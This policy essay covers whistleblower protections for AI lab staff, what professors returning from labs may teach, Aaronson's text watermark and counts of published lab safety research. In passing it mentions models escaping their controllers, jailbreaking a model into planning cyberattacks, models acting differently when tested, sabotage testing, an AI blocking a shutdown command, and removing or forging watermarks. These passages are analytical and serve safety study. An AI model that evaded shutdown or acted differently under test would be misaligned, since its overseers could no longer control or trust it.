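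### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. It applies to companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power, and it imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), California was still deciding how to implement the law in November 2026.

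Under a California rule that predates SB 53, any employee may report a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a manager. SB 53 created new violations to report. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, these include a large lab's failure to follow its own published safety framework, its failure to report a serious incident to the state within 15 days, and materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

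Some employees may also report a danger that breaks no law. The Act calls them "covered employees" and defines them as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This definition probably covers most safety researchers, but the courts may have to decide who else it covers.

Such a danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk", which the text on the legal website FindLaw defines as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its controllers. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths apparently wouldn't qualify, and neither would a cyberattack that a human directs, however large.

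Late amendments removed freelancers, temporary workers, outside partners and board members from the law's protection, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. "Illusion" seems too strong, since every employee may still report a violation. A contractor who works full-time for one lab for years might persuade a court that she is really an employee, but an unpaid visiting academic has little chance.

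The Act doesn't mention former employees. A professor who has returned to her university could argue that the lab broke the law when it gave her a contract that stopped her from reporting. The text on FindLaw partly supports her, because it forbids a lab to "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" such a contract with a covered employee. Her position would be stronger if she reported before her leave ended.

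A large lab must also give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. It must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. State fines for retaliation cannot exceed $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for these companies, but an employee can also sue. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

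Without such a rule, it is very hard to prove why a company dismissed someone. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, an accusation she denies.

### The proposed federal law

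The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more people. It covers current and former employees and contractors who report any of the following:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology
- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

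The bill sets no minimum number of deaths and requires only a reasonable belief. A person may report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress or someone with authority inside the company, and no contract can waive these rights. But the bill defines an employer as someone who pays for the work, so it does not cover an unpaid visiting academic.

*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) supports the bill but recommends that Congress delete the phrase "appropriately respond". The phrase would require a whistleblower to prove both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately, and the company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response it made. The paper also recommends protecting staff of outside testing organisations and people who report breaches of state AI laws.

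Another weakness is that the bill makes an NDA unenforceable against a whistleblower but doesn't punish a company for writing it. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to copy the SEC's rule, and cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which found that sweeping NDAs discourage reports even when unenforceable, because employees don't know the NDAs can't be enforced. It is also unclear whether the bill would stop a company from taking back equity.

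The bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A later bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, includes its own version. In December *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three more bills on frontier AI, none of which would override stronger state laws. A professor can't rely on any of these proposals until Congress passes it.

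### Europe and Britain

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, former staff, contractors, volunteers and unpaid trainees, so a visiting academic who learned of a breach through her work would probably qualify. She needs reasonable grounds to believe her information is true. She can report the breach inside the company or to an authority, and the European Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous channel since November 2025.

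The directive also protects some public disclosures. A professor may go public if she has reported to an authority and it hasn't acted in time, normally within three months. She may also go public straight away if she reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent danger or that the authority would probably not deal with the problem. The protection could then cover a newspaper interview and, in principle, a paper. But EU countries apply the directive through their own laws, and a professor who worked in San Francisco might struggle to use any of those laws against a lawsuit in California.

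The directive covers only breaches of law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a lab that ignores a serious danger may be breaking the law in Europe but not in the United States.

In Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 allows a worker to report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no law has been broken, if she reasonably believes that the report is in the public interest. Any contract term that would stop her is void, including the lifelong ban on criticism in some Google DeepMind contracts. The Act covers employees, agency staff and many contractors, and it usually still covers them after they leave. It generally excludes volunteers and the genuinely self-employed, so an unpaid visiting professor probably has no protection.

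A professor reporting wrongdoing would normally go to her employer or to a regulator on an official list. Telling a newspaper is much riskier. She has to believe that her information is substantially true, act reasonably and not be seeking personal gain. She usually also needs to have tried the official route first, or to have good reason to fear a cover-up or retaliation. A professor who sold the story in a book might well fail that test.

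| Law | Former staff | Contractors | Unpaid visiting academics | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret immunity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| US labour law | Usually, except supervisors | No | No | Sometimes, about working conditions |
| SB 53 | Unclear | Mostly no | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
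| EU directive | Yes | Yes | Probably | Under conditions |
| UK law | Usually | Many | Probably not | Under strict conditions |

### Why the laws rarely protect a paper

Legislators have a reason to favour reports to officials, because a regulator can investigate a danger without passing the lab's secrets to its competitors. Bullock and Arnold defend the federal bill's limits by arguing that a very broad law might let disgruntled employees hand important technical secrets to rivals. They accept that the bill would probably not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups.

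Reporting to an official works only if the official can act on the report. LawAI doubts that this is true in California, where the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a lab hasn't broken the law. It also finds no federal authority with established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. A professor could therefore report a serious danger, keep her legal protection and see nothing happen. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure where reporting has failed or is futile, or where the danger is imminent and serious. That seems a reasonable compromise, although someone would still have to decide when an official had failed.

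### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them because many of the risks that worried them weren't yet illegal, so they asked the companies to make four promises voluntarily. The table shows AI for Less Suffering's summary of the promises beside what the labs have done since.

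| Principle | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism about risks | OpenAI dropped its clause in 2024, Anthropic began removing its own that year, and Google shortened the ban for new staff in 2026 |
| A verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns | OpenAI set up a hotline, and SB 53 now requires large labs to have an anonymous internal channel |
| A culture that lets staff criticise the company over risks, including to regulators and the public | Hard to check from outside |
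| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | No frontier lab is known to have agreed |

A professor would gain most from the fourth principle, because it would sometimes let her publish her evidence. It is also the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide for herself when the other routes had failed. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, the former OpenAI researcher Saunders separates trade secrets from other confidential information. He defines trade secrets as technical information that another organisation could use to replicate a system. Other confidential information includes internal discussions and details of safety systems that give no competitive advantage. This distinction might help, because a lab could let people disclose the other information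 as a last resort and still protect its trade secrets.

Some labs have put their internal rules in writing. OpenAI has published a Raising Concerns Policy for its staff. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of that policy. It also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. Google's public code of conduct bans retaliation in general terms.

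If a lab publishes its internal reporting policy, outsiders can compare its behaviour with its promises, and a court might hold the lab to them. The policy doesn't show how many people use the reporting channel or what managers do with the reports they receive. A professor who has left the lab may not be able to use the channel.

### Three cases

Suppose a professor has just returned to campus after two years as an employee on the safety team of a large California lab. She signed a broad NDA that mentions the trade-secret immunity.

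Suppose thieves copied one of the lab's models and used it to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient died as a result. SB 53 required the lab to report this to the state, but the lab never did. The professor can tell the state attorney general in confidence, and the immunity covers any trade secrets in her report. Her protection from retaliation under SB 53 is less certain because she has left the lab. A former contractor would also have the immunity but probably no protection under SB 53. The federal bill would cover the professor's report too, since the theft exposed a security lapse. None of these protections lets her describe the theft in a lecture unless she draws on an account the state has published.

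**A serious but lawful risk.** Bullock and Arnold imagine a model that users can trick into planning cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. The lab adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get round, and releases the model. Suppose the lab has been honest about this and has broken no law. SB 53 doesn't cover the risk, because the damage is below its threshold and a human would be directing the attacks. The trade-secret immunity doesn't apply, because the professor doesn't suspect a violation. She would probably have protection in Britain if the attacks could endanger someone's health, and the federal bill might give her some in the United States. For now, her safest option is to ask a lawyer whether the lab has in fact broken some law, perhaps in Europe. Otherwise, she can only use public evidence about similar models to warn people.

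**A misleading claim about safety tests.** The lab announces that its new model passed every test for help with biological weapons. The professor knows that it failed two tests the announcement left out. This is easier to report than the lawful risk, even though the model may be less dangerous. SB 53 prohibits large labs from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the immunity protects her if she reports the claim to the attorney general. If the lab made the same claim to investors, she can also go to the SEC, as could a contractor or an unpaid visitor. The lab might reply that it left out the two tests in good faith because they were badly designed.

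She still can't report the two failures in a paper to correct the announcement. She could point out that the lab hasn't published a full list of its tests and ask it to do so. But if she publicly asks whether the model failed any others, readers who know she worked there may infer that it did.

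## What can be taught to students

What a professor may tell students depends mainly on her NDA and trade-secret law, and in practice also on how she tells them. Whistleblower laws don't protect ordinary teaching, because a class isn't a report of wrongdoing.

### Four ways to pass on knowledge

Telling one student a secret is a disclosure, just as telling 300 people is. The two differ in how far the information is likely to spread and what the lab could prove afterwards.

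| Act | Who gets the information | Evidence it leaves | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public lecture | Anyone, including competitors | A recording, slides, students' notes | She answers a question without thinking and makes a secret public |
| Closed seminar | A small group that has usually signed nothing | Private notes and memories | She feels safe and says more than she should |
| Advice to a doctoral student | One person at first | Often none until the thesis appears | She uses a confidential result without revealing it |
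| Handing over code, data or prompts | Whoever receives the file | An exact copy | The lab may own the material even if nothing in it is secret |

A professor needs the lab's permission to share its confidential information, even in a closed seminar. One of the students may start an internship at a rival lab that summer.

Even a harmless-looking prompt can contain sensitive information. Safety researchers often use one model to grade another's answers, and the grading prompt may include exactly what the lab counts as dangerous. A professor can explain in a lecture how to write a good grading prompt. But giving a student the lab's own prompt would disclose a confidential text that the lab owns and that might help someone get around its filters. It would be safer for the professor and student to write a new prompt for a public model, provided she doesn't reconstruct the old one from memory.

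### Harry Collins and the laser builders

Much of what makes a professor a better teacher after two years at a lab is tacit knowledge, which isn't written down. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied this kind of knowledge by following physicists who were trying to build a new gas laser (*The TEA Set*, 1974). A Canadian defence laboratory had first operated the laser in 1968, but the design stayed classified until 1970. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days.

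Collins chose the laser partly because he could easily tell whether someone had learned to build one by checking whether it worked. Physicists who relied on written instructions failed. Laboratories succeeded only after visits or close contact with people who had a working laser. The original builders couldn't say exactly which of their habits made it work, so they weren't necessarily hiding anything.

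In a later case, Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat Russian physicists' measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) blames at least part of the delay on the failure to pass on tacit knowledge. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he compares science to learning a language or a culture.

The comparison with AI isn't perfect. People can copy code exactly, unlike a physicist's manual skill. But a failed laser is obvious, while a student may not realise that a safety test is badly designed, because it still produces a number.

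### Which skills pass on without secrets

Noticing flawed results is probably the easiest part of safety work to teach without disclosing confidential information, because the flaw is in the student's own data. Suppose a student reports that a public model refused 98% of dangerous requests. The professor asks to read 20 of the refusals, and they discover that the grading program counted blank answers as refusals. The student learns to look at the raw answers before trusting a percentage, and the lesson uses only public material.

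Evaluation design is nearly as easy to teach. The professor can show a student how to run a test on a model deliberately made unsafe, to check that the test catches it, and how to reword the questions to see whether the model behaves differently when they look like a test. The professor has to be more careful about recommending an unusual check only because they saw the usual ones fail on a particular model at the lab.

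Choosing research problems is the hardest skill to separate from confidential facts. Some of a professor's taste is general, such as a preference for questions where either answer would be informative. But her sense of which problems are urgent may come from knowing what the lab has already solved or plans to release. That sense also goes out of date quickly, so it may mislead a student who relies on it three years later.

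### Safety courses at Harvard and Toronto

Boaz Barak works part-time at Harvard and part-time on OpenAI's alignment team, which tries to make models behave as intended. The syllabus for his AI safety course, *CS 2881R* (2025), shows how someone who currently works at a lab teaches in public. The readings for the lecture on training models are published papers and articles, including work from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

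The assignments rest on public sources too. The entry homework in Barak's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) required applicants to reproduce a published result on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave more widely. According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by the head teaching assistant, 274 people filled in the interest form. Students later recreated one of five suggested papers and changed something, such as the model or the data, to see whether the finding held up. The teaching assistant thinks academics are well placed to do this kind of checking, since many safety papers report that a method worked without showing when it fails.

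Harvard recorded most of the lectures and put them online, though outside speakers could ask not to be recorded. Barak (2026) has continued to post videos and students' notes from this autumn's lectures. The speakers presumably thought that what they said on camera was safe to share, but the recordings don't show whether their employers had approved it.

Barak has said more about his conflict of interest than about secrecy. The syllabus tells students about his job at OpenAI and whom to contact if it bothers them. His blog sometimes says that his opinions don't represent OpenAI or Harvard. These notices don't explain what his contract prevents him from discussing in class.

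Barak's job at OpenAI affects which public material he teaches. He wrote in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (Barak, 2025) that he found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI and knew its work better. His examples were deliberative alignment, a method of training models to reason about written safety rules, and the company's model spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI has published both. He also brought in speakers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and independent research groups.

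In the course evaluations (Harvard, 2025), one student complained that the course took industry work on safety "as gospel" and that the recordings discouraged controversial discussion. But 27 of the 29 students who answered a question about this felt comfortable expressing opinions on controversial topics. Another student valued getting a sense of the conversations inside OpenAI and Anthropic, which is close to what Collins meant by learning a culture. The course got the top rating from 23 of 30 students for pointing them towards a possible dissertation topic or research lab, but students can't judge what Barak left out.

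Professors can also bring ideas from the classroom to the lab. After students wrote their own model specs in class, Barak said the discussion might inform his thinking about future changes to OpenAI's spec. Most students would probably be flattered, but a student with an unpublished idea may want to ask what her teacher could do with it before sharing it.

Grosse has a similar double role, as a Toronto professor and a member of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. *About This Course*, the introduction to his 2024 alignment class, says the course will use ordinary research papers where they exist and lectures where nobody has yet organised the material. About half of the course covers idealised mathematical models of powerful AI, which don't depend on any company's data. Grosse also wanted to teach research norms and strategies, but warned that people in the field were still working them out.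 The page doesn't mention Anthropic or any limits on what he could teach.

David Duvenaud, another Toronto professor, led an evaluations team at Anthropic during a sabbatical, so his case is closer to that of a professor returning from a lab. The announcement of his public talk *Avoiding A.I. Disasters* lists two published Anthropic papers on testing models for sabotage as recommended reading.

All this suggests that a good safety course doesn't need confidential material, but students may still miss something without it. Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues (2026) use Meta's Llama 3, then almost two years old, as the main example in *Large-Scale Distributed Training*, a lecture for a Stanford course that isn't about safety. They point out that OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4. Even a professor who knows how a lab trains its newest model would have to teach from the same example.

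One advantage of public courses over private advice is that other people can reuse them. The Fields Academy's 2026–27 graduate course, *Mathematics for AI Safety*, lists both Grosse's and Barak's lecture notes as resources.

### Why a thesis can't rest on a secret

A doctoral student's examiners may ask for the evidence behind any claim she makes. If she writes that a method fails on large models and her only evidence is something her supervisor saw at a lab, she can't answer them. Citing a private conversation wouldn't help, because the examiners couldn't check it and the citation itself might disclose the lab's secret.

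Some universities let a student delay public access to a thesis, for example while she applies for a patent. The examiners still read it, so she would need the lab's consent even to show it to them. She would also have trouble using the work to get a job while nobody else could read it.

The supervisor may still want to steer her away from a dead end like the failed method described earlier. One way is to have every student write down, before starting, what result would make them abandon the project, and then run the cheapest experiment that could produce that result within two months. A student with an idea that won't work then has a good chance of finding out for herself, without the supervisor singling her out. This only works if the problem shows up on a model the university can afford to run.

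She could also tell all her new students that there are subjects she can't discuss and that they should get a second opinion on their topics from someone who hasn't worked at a lab. If she says "I can't comment" about many ideas, including some she knows nothing about, students will learn less from hearing it about any one of them. She has to do this consistently, because a usually frank supervisor who suddenly goes quiet has more or less answered the question.

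Even lawful steering has a drawback for the student, who has to trust a judgement that she can't examine and that could be wrong. The lab may have abandoned the method because of a bug or a deadline, and a patient student might have made it work. Barak wrote of his students' experiments that hearing about failures may be even more useful to researchers than seeing the finished product, but a student who is told only "don't bother" doesn't hear what went wrong.

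### The AAUP's principles

The American Association of University Professors has long tried to protect teaching from outside control. Its 1940 *Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure* says teachers are entitled to freedom in the classroom when discussing their subject, and that research for money should be based on an understanding with the university.

The AAUP's *Recommended Principles to Guide Academy-Industry Relationships* (2014) allow a publication delay of at most 30 to 60 days for a sponsor to remove confidential information or apply for a patent, which is stricter than Stanford's 90 days. The AAUP considers it inappropriate for a campus to host confidential research that nobody may publish. It also advises professors not to sign consulting contracts that undermine their ability to express expert opinions in public, except on matters that are explicitly classified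 or proprietary.

By that standard, a consultant could sign an NDA that covers real secrets, but not a promise never to criticise the lab. An NDA that treats everything about the company as confidential would be hard to defend, because an exception that broad would leave little of the rule. The principles give less guidance on a professor who takes leave and becomes an ordinary employee.

The 1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure doesn't bind a lab. Many universities have written it into their own rules, so a professor may be able to rely on it if her university punishes her for a lecture. It would give her little defence if the lab sued her for breaking a contract she had signed voluntarily.

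### Export rules in the classroom

American export controls can apply to a conversation in an office in Boston. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. (Permanent residents are exempt.) Many doctoral students in AI are foreign nationals, so universities depend heavily on three exclusions from the rules:

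- **Published information.** Anyone may share what is already available to the public without restrictions.
- **Catalogue courses.** The rules don't cover information that a teacher releases through instruction in a course listed in a university's catalogue, or in its teaching laboratory.
- **Fundamental research.** This means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers haven't accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

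In an example from the Commerce Department's guidance, a professor who teaches foreign students a graduate course on very fast integrated circuits needs no export licence, even if she discusses her own unpublished results. This exclusion for teaching doesn't obviously extend to private advice outside the course. It also has no effect on an NDA, so a lecture that is legal under export law can still break her contract.

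The exclusion for fundamental research depends on freedom to publish. A sponsor may review a paper only to protect patent rights, if the delay is temporary, or to make sure the paper doesn't reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied. If the researchers give a company the power to refuse publication, the work no longer counts as intended for publication, and the exclusion stops applying until the restriction ends. A professor's informal promise could have the same effect as a clause in the university's contract, and the university might not know about it.

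If she loses the exclusion, whether she needs a licence depends on the technology, the student's country of origin and what the student will use the technology for. Much ordinary machine-learning work isn't on the list of specially controlled technologies, but the government has changed its rules on advanced chips and AI several times since 2022, so she should ask the university's export office before the project starts.

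The exclusion covers the results of the research, but not all the information used to produce them. If a professor brings controlled technical information from a lab into a campus project, she may still need a licence before showing it to a foreign student in her group, even if the lab has given permission and she intends to publish all the results.

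## How much lab safety research reaches published papers

Most of these difficulties disappear once a result is published in a paper, but it is hard to find out how often that happens. Scott Aaronson, a Texas computer scientist who spent two years at OpenAI, never wrote a paper about his best-known work there, a hidden watermark for text from language models. Google and Anthropic now use versions of it anyway.

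### How the watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates the probability of every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's scheme replaces the random pick with one that depends on a secret key and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Suppose a model has written "After lunch we walked to the" and is choosing among three words. For each candidate, the software uses the key, the last few words and the candidate itself to compute a number r between 0 and 1. These numbers look random to anyone without the key. The software then picks the word with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the word's probability. Aaronson gave this rule in an April 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety.

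| Next word | Probability p | Secret number r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| park | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| river | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| museum | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.03 |

"River" wins here, although "park" is twice as probable. The secret numbers change with the preceding words, and in the long run "park" wins 60% of the time, just as it would without the watermark. So the watermark doesn't make the writing worse, which surprised many people when Aaronson explained it.

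To check a text later, the detector needs the key but not the prompt. It recalculates r for each word in the text and adds up the values of ln(1/(1−r)). "River" scores 1.61. Unwatermarked text averages 1 per word. Watermarked text averages more because the rule favours words with a large r, and for choices like the one in the table the average is about 1.69. A hundred such words would score around 169 instead of 100, and chance rarely moves that total by more than 20 or 30.

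Real text contains less signal because the model often has almost no choice of next word, and after "2 + 2 =" there is nothing to watermark. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens the detector needs is proportional to (1/δ²) × log(1/α), where δ is the average entropy per token (a measure of how open each choice is) and α is the acceptable error rate. Halving the average entropy therefore quadruples the length of text needed, while cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 only doubles it. Changing a few words leaves most of the signal, but translating the text into another language removes it.

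### What became public, and when

Aaronson worked out the scheme in autumn 2022, a few months into his leave, and described it on his campus that November. *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* explains the easy case, where all the candidate words are equally probable, but leaves out the general rule. Aaronson also said that Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, had built a working prototype that needed a few hundred tokens to give a reasonable signal. He hoped the company would add it to future versions of GPT and said he was "excited to share details soon".

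He shared most of them in talks and interviews. By the following April he had given Filan the full rule, the detection score and the detail that the prototype used runs of five tokens. He gave a public lecture at Stanford that October, *Neurocryptography* (2023), and at some point he explained the scheme at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. He kept speaking about it after his leave, including in a Rutgers webinar (2024) and at a watermarking workshop at ICLR (2025), a large machine-learning conference.

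OpenAI didn't use the watermark. In August 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that staff had argued about it for roughly two years and that it had been ready for about one. It was reportedly 99.9% effective (Daily Nous, *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years*, 2024). The newspaper had also seen internal surveys from April 2023, which Willison (2024) quotes. People worldwide supported the idea of a detection tool by four to one, but nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

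OpenAI then confirmed that the watermarking method existed in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It said that people could easily remove the watermark with a translation system or another model, and that it might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. OpenAI had decided to work on images and audio first.

Aaronson's explanation is that OpenAI's leaders worried mostly about losing customers to a competitor. The survey supports him, and so does what happened after the EU required AI providers to mark generated text. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would carry a watermark, and it credited Aaronson's 2022 proposal with starting the family of methods it uses (*How Claude's text watermark works* (2026)). On 5 October OpenAI followed with a system called textGrain for eligible users in the EU, which business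 customers elsewhere can switch on (Abu-Fadel (2026), *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). OpenAI began in the one market where its rivals have the same duty, which fits a fear of losing customers but doesn't rule out the company's own reasons.

### What confidentiality explains

| Part of the work | When outsiders got it | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| The rule for choosing words | Within months | Nothing much |
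| A paper with the full proof | Never | Aaronson didn't finish one in time |
| How well the prototype worked on ChatGPT's text | Partly, in August 2024 | Probably confidentiality |
| OpenAI's user surveys | August 2024, through a leak | Confidentiality |
| A watermark in ChatGPT | October 2026, in the EU | A business decision |
| The secret key | Never | The detector's security |

Aaronson blames himself for the missing paper on his watermarking scheme, although it looks like the result of company secrecy. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* (2026), he wrote that by the time he sat down to write the paper, the field had already absorbed his scheme and moved beyond it. That is believable, since Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a rival method in 2023, and Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir later improved on Aaronson's. He doesn't say whether OpenAI had to approve his talks, but it could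 hardly have treated the idea as a trade secret after he had presented it at Anthropic.

Aaronson had no equity and knew of no non-disparagement agreement. In May 2024, shortly before his leave ended, he also wrote that, as far as he knew, he was under no NDA whose existence he had to hide. He could still have been under an ordinary NDA, and his statement doesn't cover anything he signed later, but he has since criticised OpenAI's decision by name.

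Confidentiality probably explains the lack of test data. Anyone could program the rule after April 2023, but only OpenAI knew how the watermark performed on real conversations, and its 2024 update described the results in words such as "highly accurate" without giving figures. A lab can evidently publish this kind of result when it wants to. Google published the method behind its own watermark, SynthID-Text, together with a test on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026).

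Releasing the key would make a watermark less useful, because anyone could then test for it. An attacker could keep editing a text until the detector no longer flagged it, or forge a watermark to make it look as if the model had written something offensive. Aaronson told Axios, in *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism*, that OpenAI was wary even of a public website where people could check a text. When the company introduced textGrain, it gave researchers access to the detector first (*Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026)).

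Aaronson's talks served many of the purposes of a paper. The law firm Cravath (2023) cited one in a guide to watermarking, and technical papers cite him for the method. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), textGrain combines his scheme with Kirchenbauer's, and its proposed detector adds up the same logarithms he described to Filan. But some of the explanation was lost. In 2022 he mentioned that his proof involved the Euler–Mascheroni constant. Four years later a reader asked him why, since there would now be no paper to look it up in, and another reader supplied an answer from ChatGPT.

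Few such cases are as favourable as his. The watermark is a wrapper around the model, so he could explain it without revealing anything about how OpenAI had built or trained GPT. A professor who found out why a particular model deceives its users could not have shared that result with Anthropic. Aaronson also had tenure, so he could do without a published paper.

### The problems he took back to Texas

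Aaronson returned to Austin with a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving to build a group that applies theoretical computer science to AI safety. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk to the UK AI Safety Institute, he listed the problems he wanted students to work on.

One problem grew directly out of Aaronson's project at OpenAI. He would like to watermark the ideas in a text instead of the words, so that the watermark survives translation and paraphrase, but first somebody has to define what that means. Boaz Barak and colleagues have shown that, under certain assumptions, no watermark can withstand every attack. One assumption is that the attacker can reach any good version of a text through small edits that never make it worse. A reader of Aaronson's blog doubted that this is realistic.

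Another problem is how to build a hidden off-switch into an AI. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues argued that someone who trains certain kinds of model can plant a secret command that nobody can find by inspecting the finished model. Researchers have since pointed out technical problems with that paper. Aaronson wondered whether developers could use such a command to shut down a dangerous AI. But an AI that couldn't find the command might still wrap itself in code that blocks any order to shut down. So he asks how to define a command that a model can remove only by damaging its own abilities.

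A third came from Paul Christiano, then at the non-profit Alignment Research Center. He conjectures that when a neural network has a surprising property, such as giving at least one positive output for every possible input, a short proof can always distinguish it from a random network. Aaronson is sceptical, because a network might have the property for reasons nobody can work out. He and an undergraduate, John Dunbar, didn't settle the question, but they identified the kinds of random network for which it makes sense. They posted the result as an ordinary paper.

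When OpenAI recruited him, its safety team was most interested in whether a weak but honest judge can force a much more powerful AI to tell the truth. Computer scientists have famous theorems about this, but they apply only to claims that can be stated mathematically, unlike "this AI will be nice."

None of these problems requires a lab's data, so students can work on them and publish freely. Two of them came from outside OpenAI. He seems to have brought back from his leave mostly an interest in the subject and a sense of which questions a theorist could help with.

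### Counting the papers

The broadest count so far of the labs' published safety research is in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025). They gathered work on generative AI by five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. They searched titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, an open database of research, for terms such as "language model", and added papers and research posts from the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI model then classified 1,178 of the 9,439 papers as work on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities.

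Most of the comparisons divide credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company gets credit for half a paper.

| Institution | Generative AI papers, after splitting | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 |
| Meta | 64 | 196 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 |
| Six universities together | 3,578 | 22 |

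Five companies published roughly 240 papers on safety and reliability in just over five years. These made up 16% of the companies' papers, compared with 12% for the universities. Google DeepMind published more of them than any university in the study. OpenAI and Anthropic published far fewer, but other researchers cited their safety work more than any university's.

The companies wrote mostly about alignment and about testing models before release, and much less about what happens once people use them. A keyword search found 8 company papers on misinformation and 9 on medicine, against 53 university papers on each. It found 6 company papers on behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion, against 16 from universities. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, although every large lab filters requests every day. A professor on leave could easily spend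 months working on filters and return knowing things that almost nobody has written about. But keyword searches miss papers that use other words, so the real gap may be smaller.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) used a narrower definition and found 80 papers. It counted papers that a leading AI company had posted on its website or whose first author listed such a company as an affiliation. The difference between 80 and 383 shows how much these totals depend on what one counts.

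The larger study, by Strauss and colleagues, also has gaps. They noticed that their data seemed to lack the final version of one of OpenAI's most influential papers, on training models to follow instructions. That paper has about 13,000 citations, while the study counts fewer than 18,000 for all of OpenAI's work. They also left out system cards, the long reports that companies publish with new models, which contain much of what is public about safety testing. Neither count would include Aaronson's watermark, because he never wrote the paper.

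Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that publication fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. This fits the reports that DeepMind had begun to delay strategic papers. However, the company was also moving researchers from pure research to its Gemini products, and publication also fell elsewhere.

### The missing denominator

None of these figures shows what share of their safety research the labs withhold. That share is the number of unpublished results divided by the total number of results, and outsiders know neither number. If a lab publishes 40 safety papers in a year, they can't tell whether it finished 50 pieces of research and withheld 20% of them or finished 400 and withheld 90%.

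A lab can publish more papers while withholding a larger share of its research. If it publishes 40 papers from 50 finished projects one year and 60 from 200 the next, the withheld share rises from 20% to 70%. A fall in publications could mean more secrecy, a smaller safety team or a switch to fewer and larger projects. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* acknowledges that leaving out unpublished work is potentially a significant limitation. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so a company has a commercial reason to withhold it.

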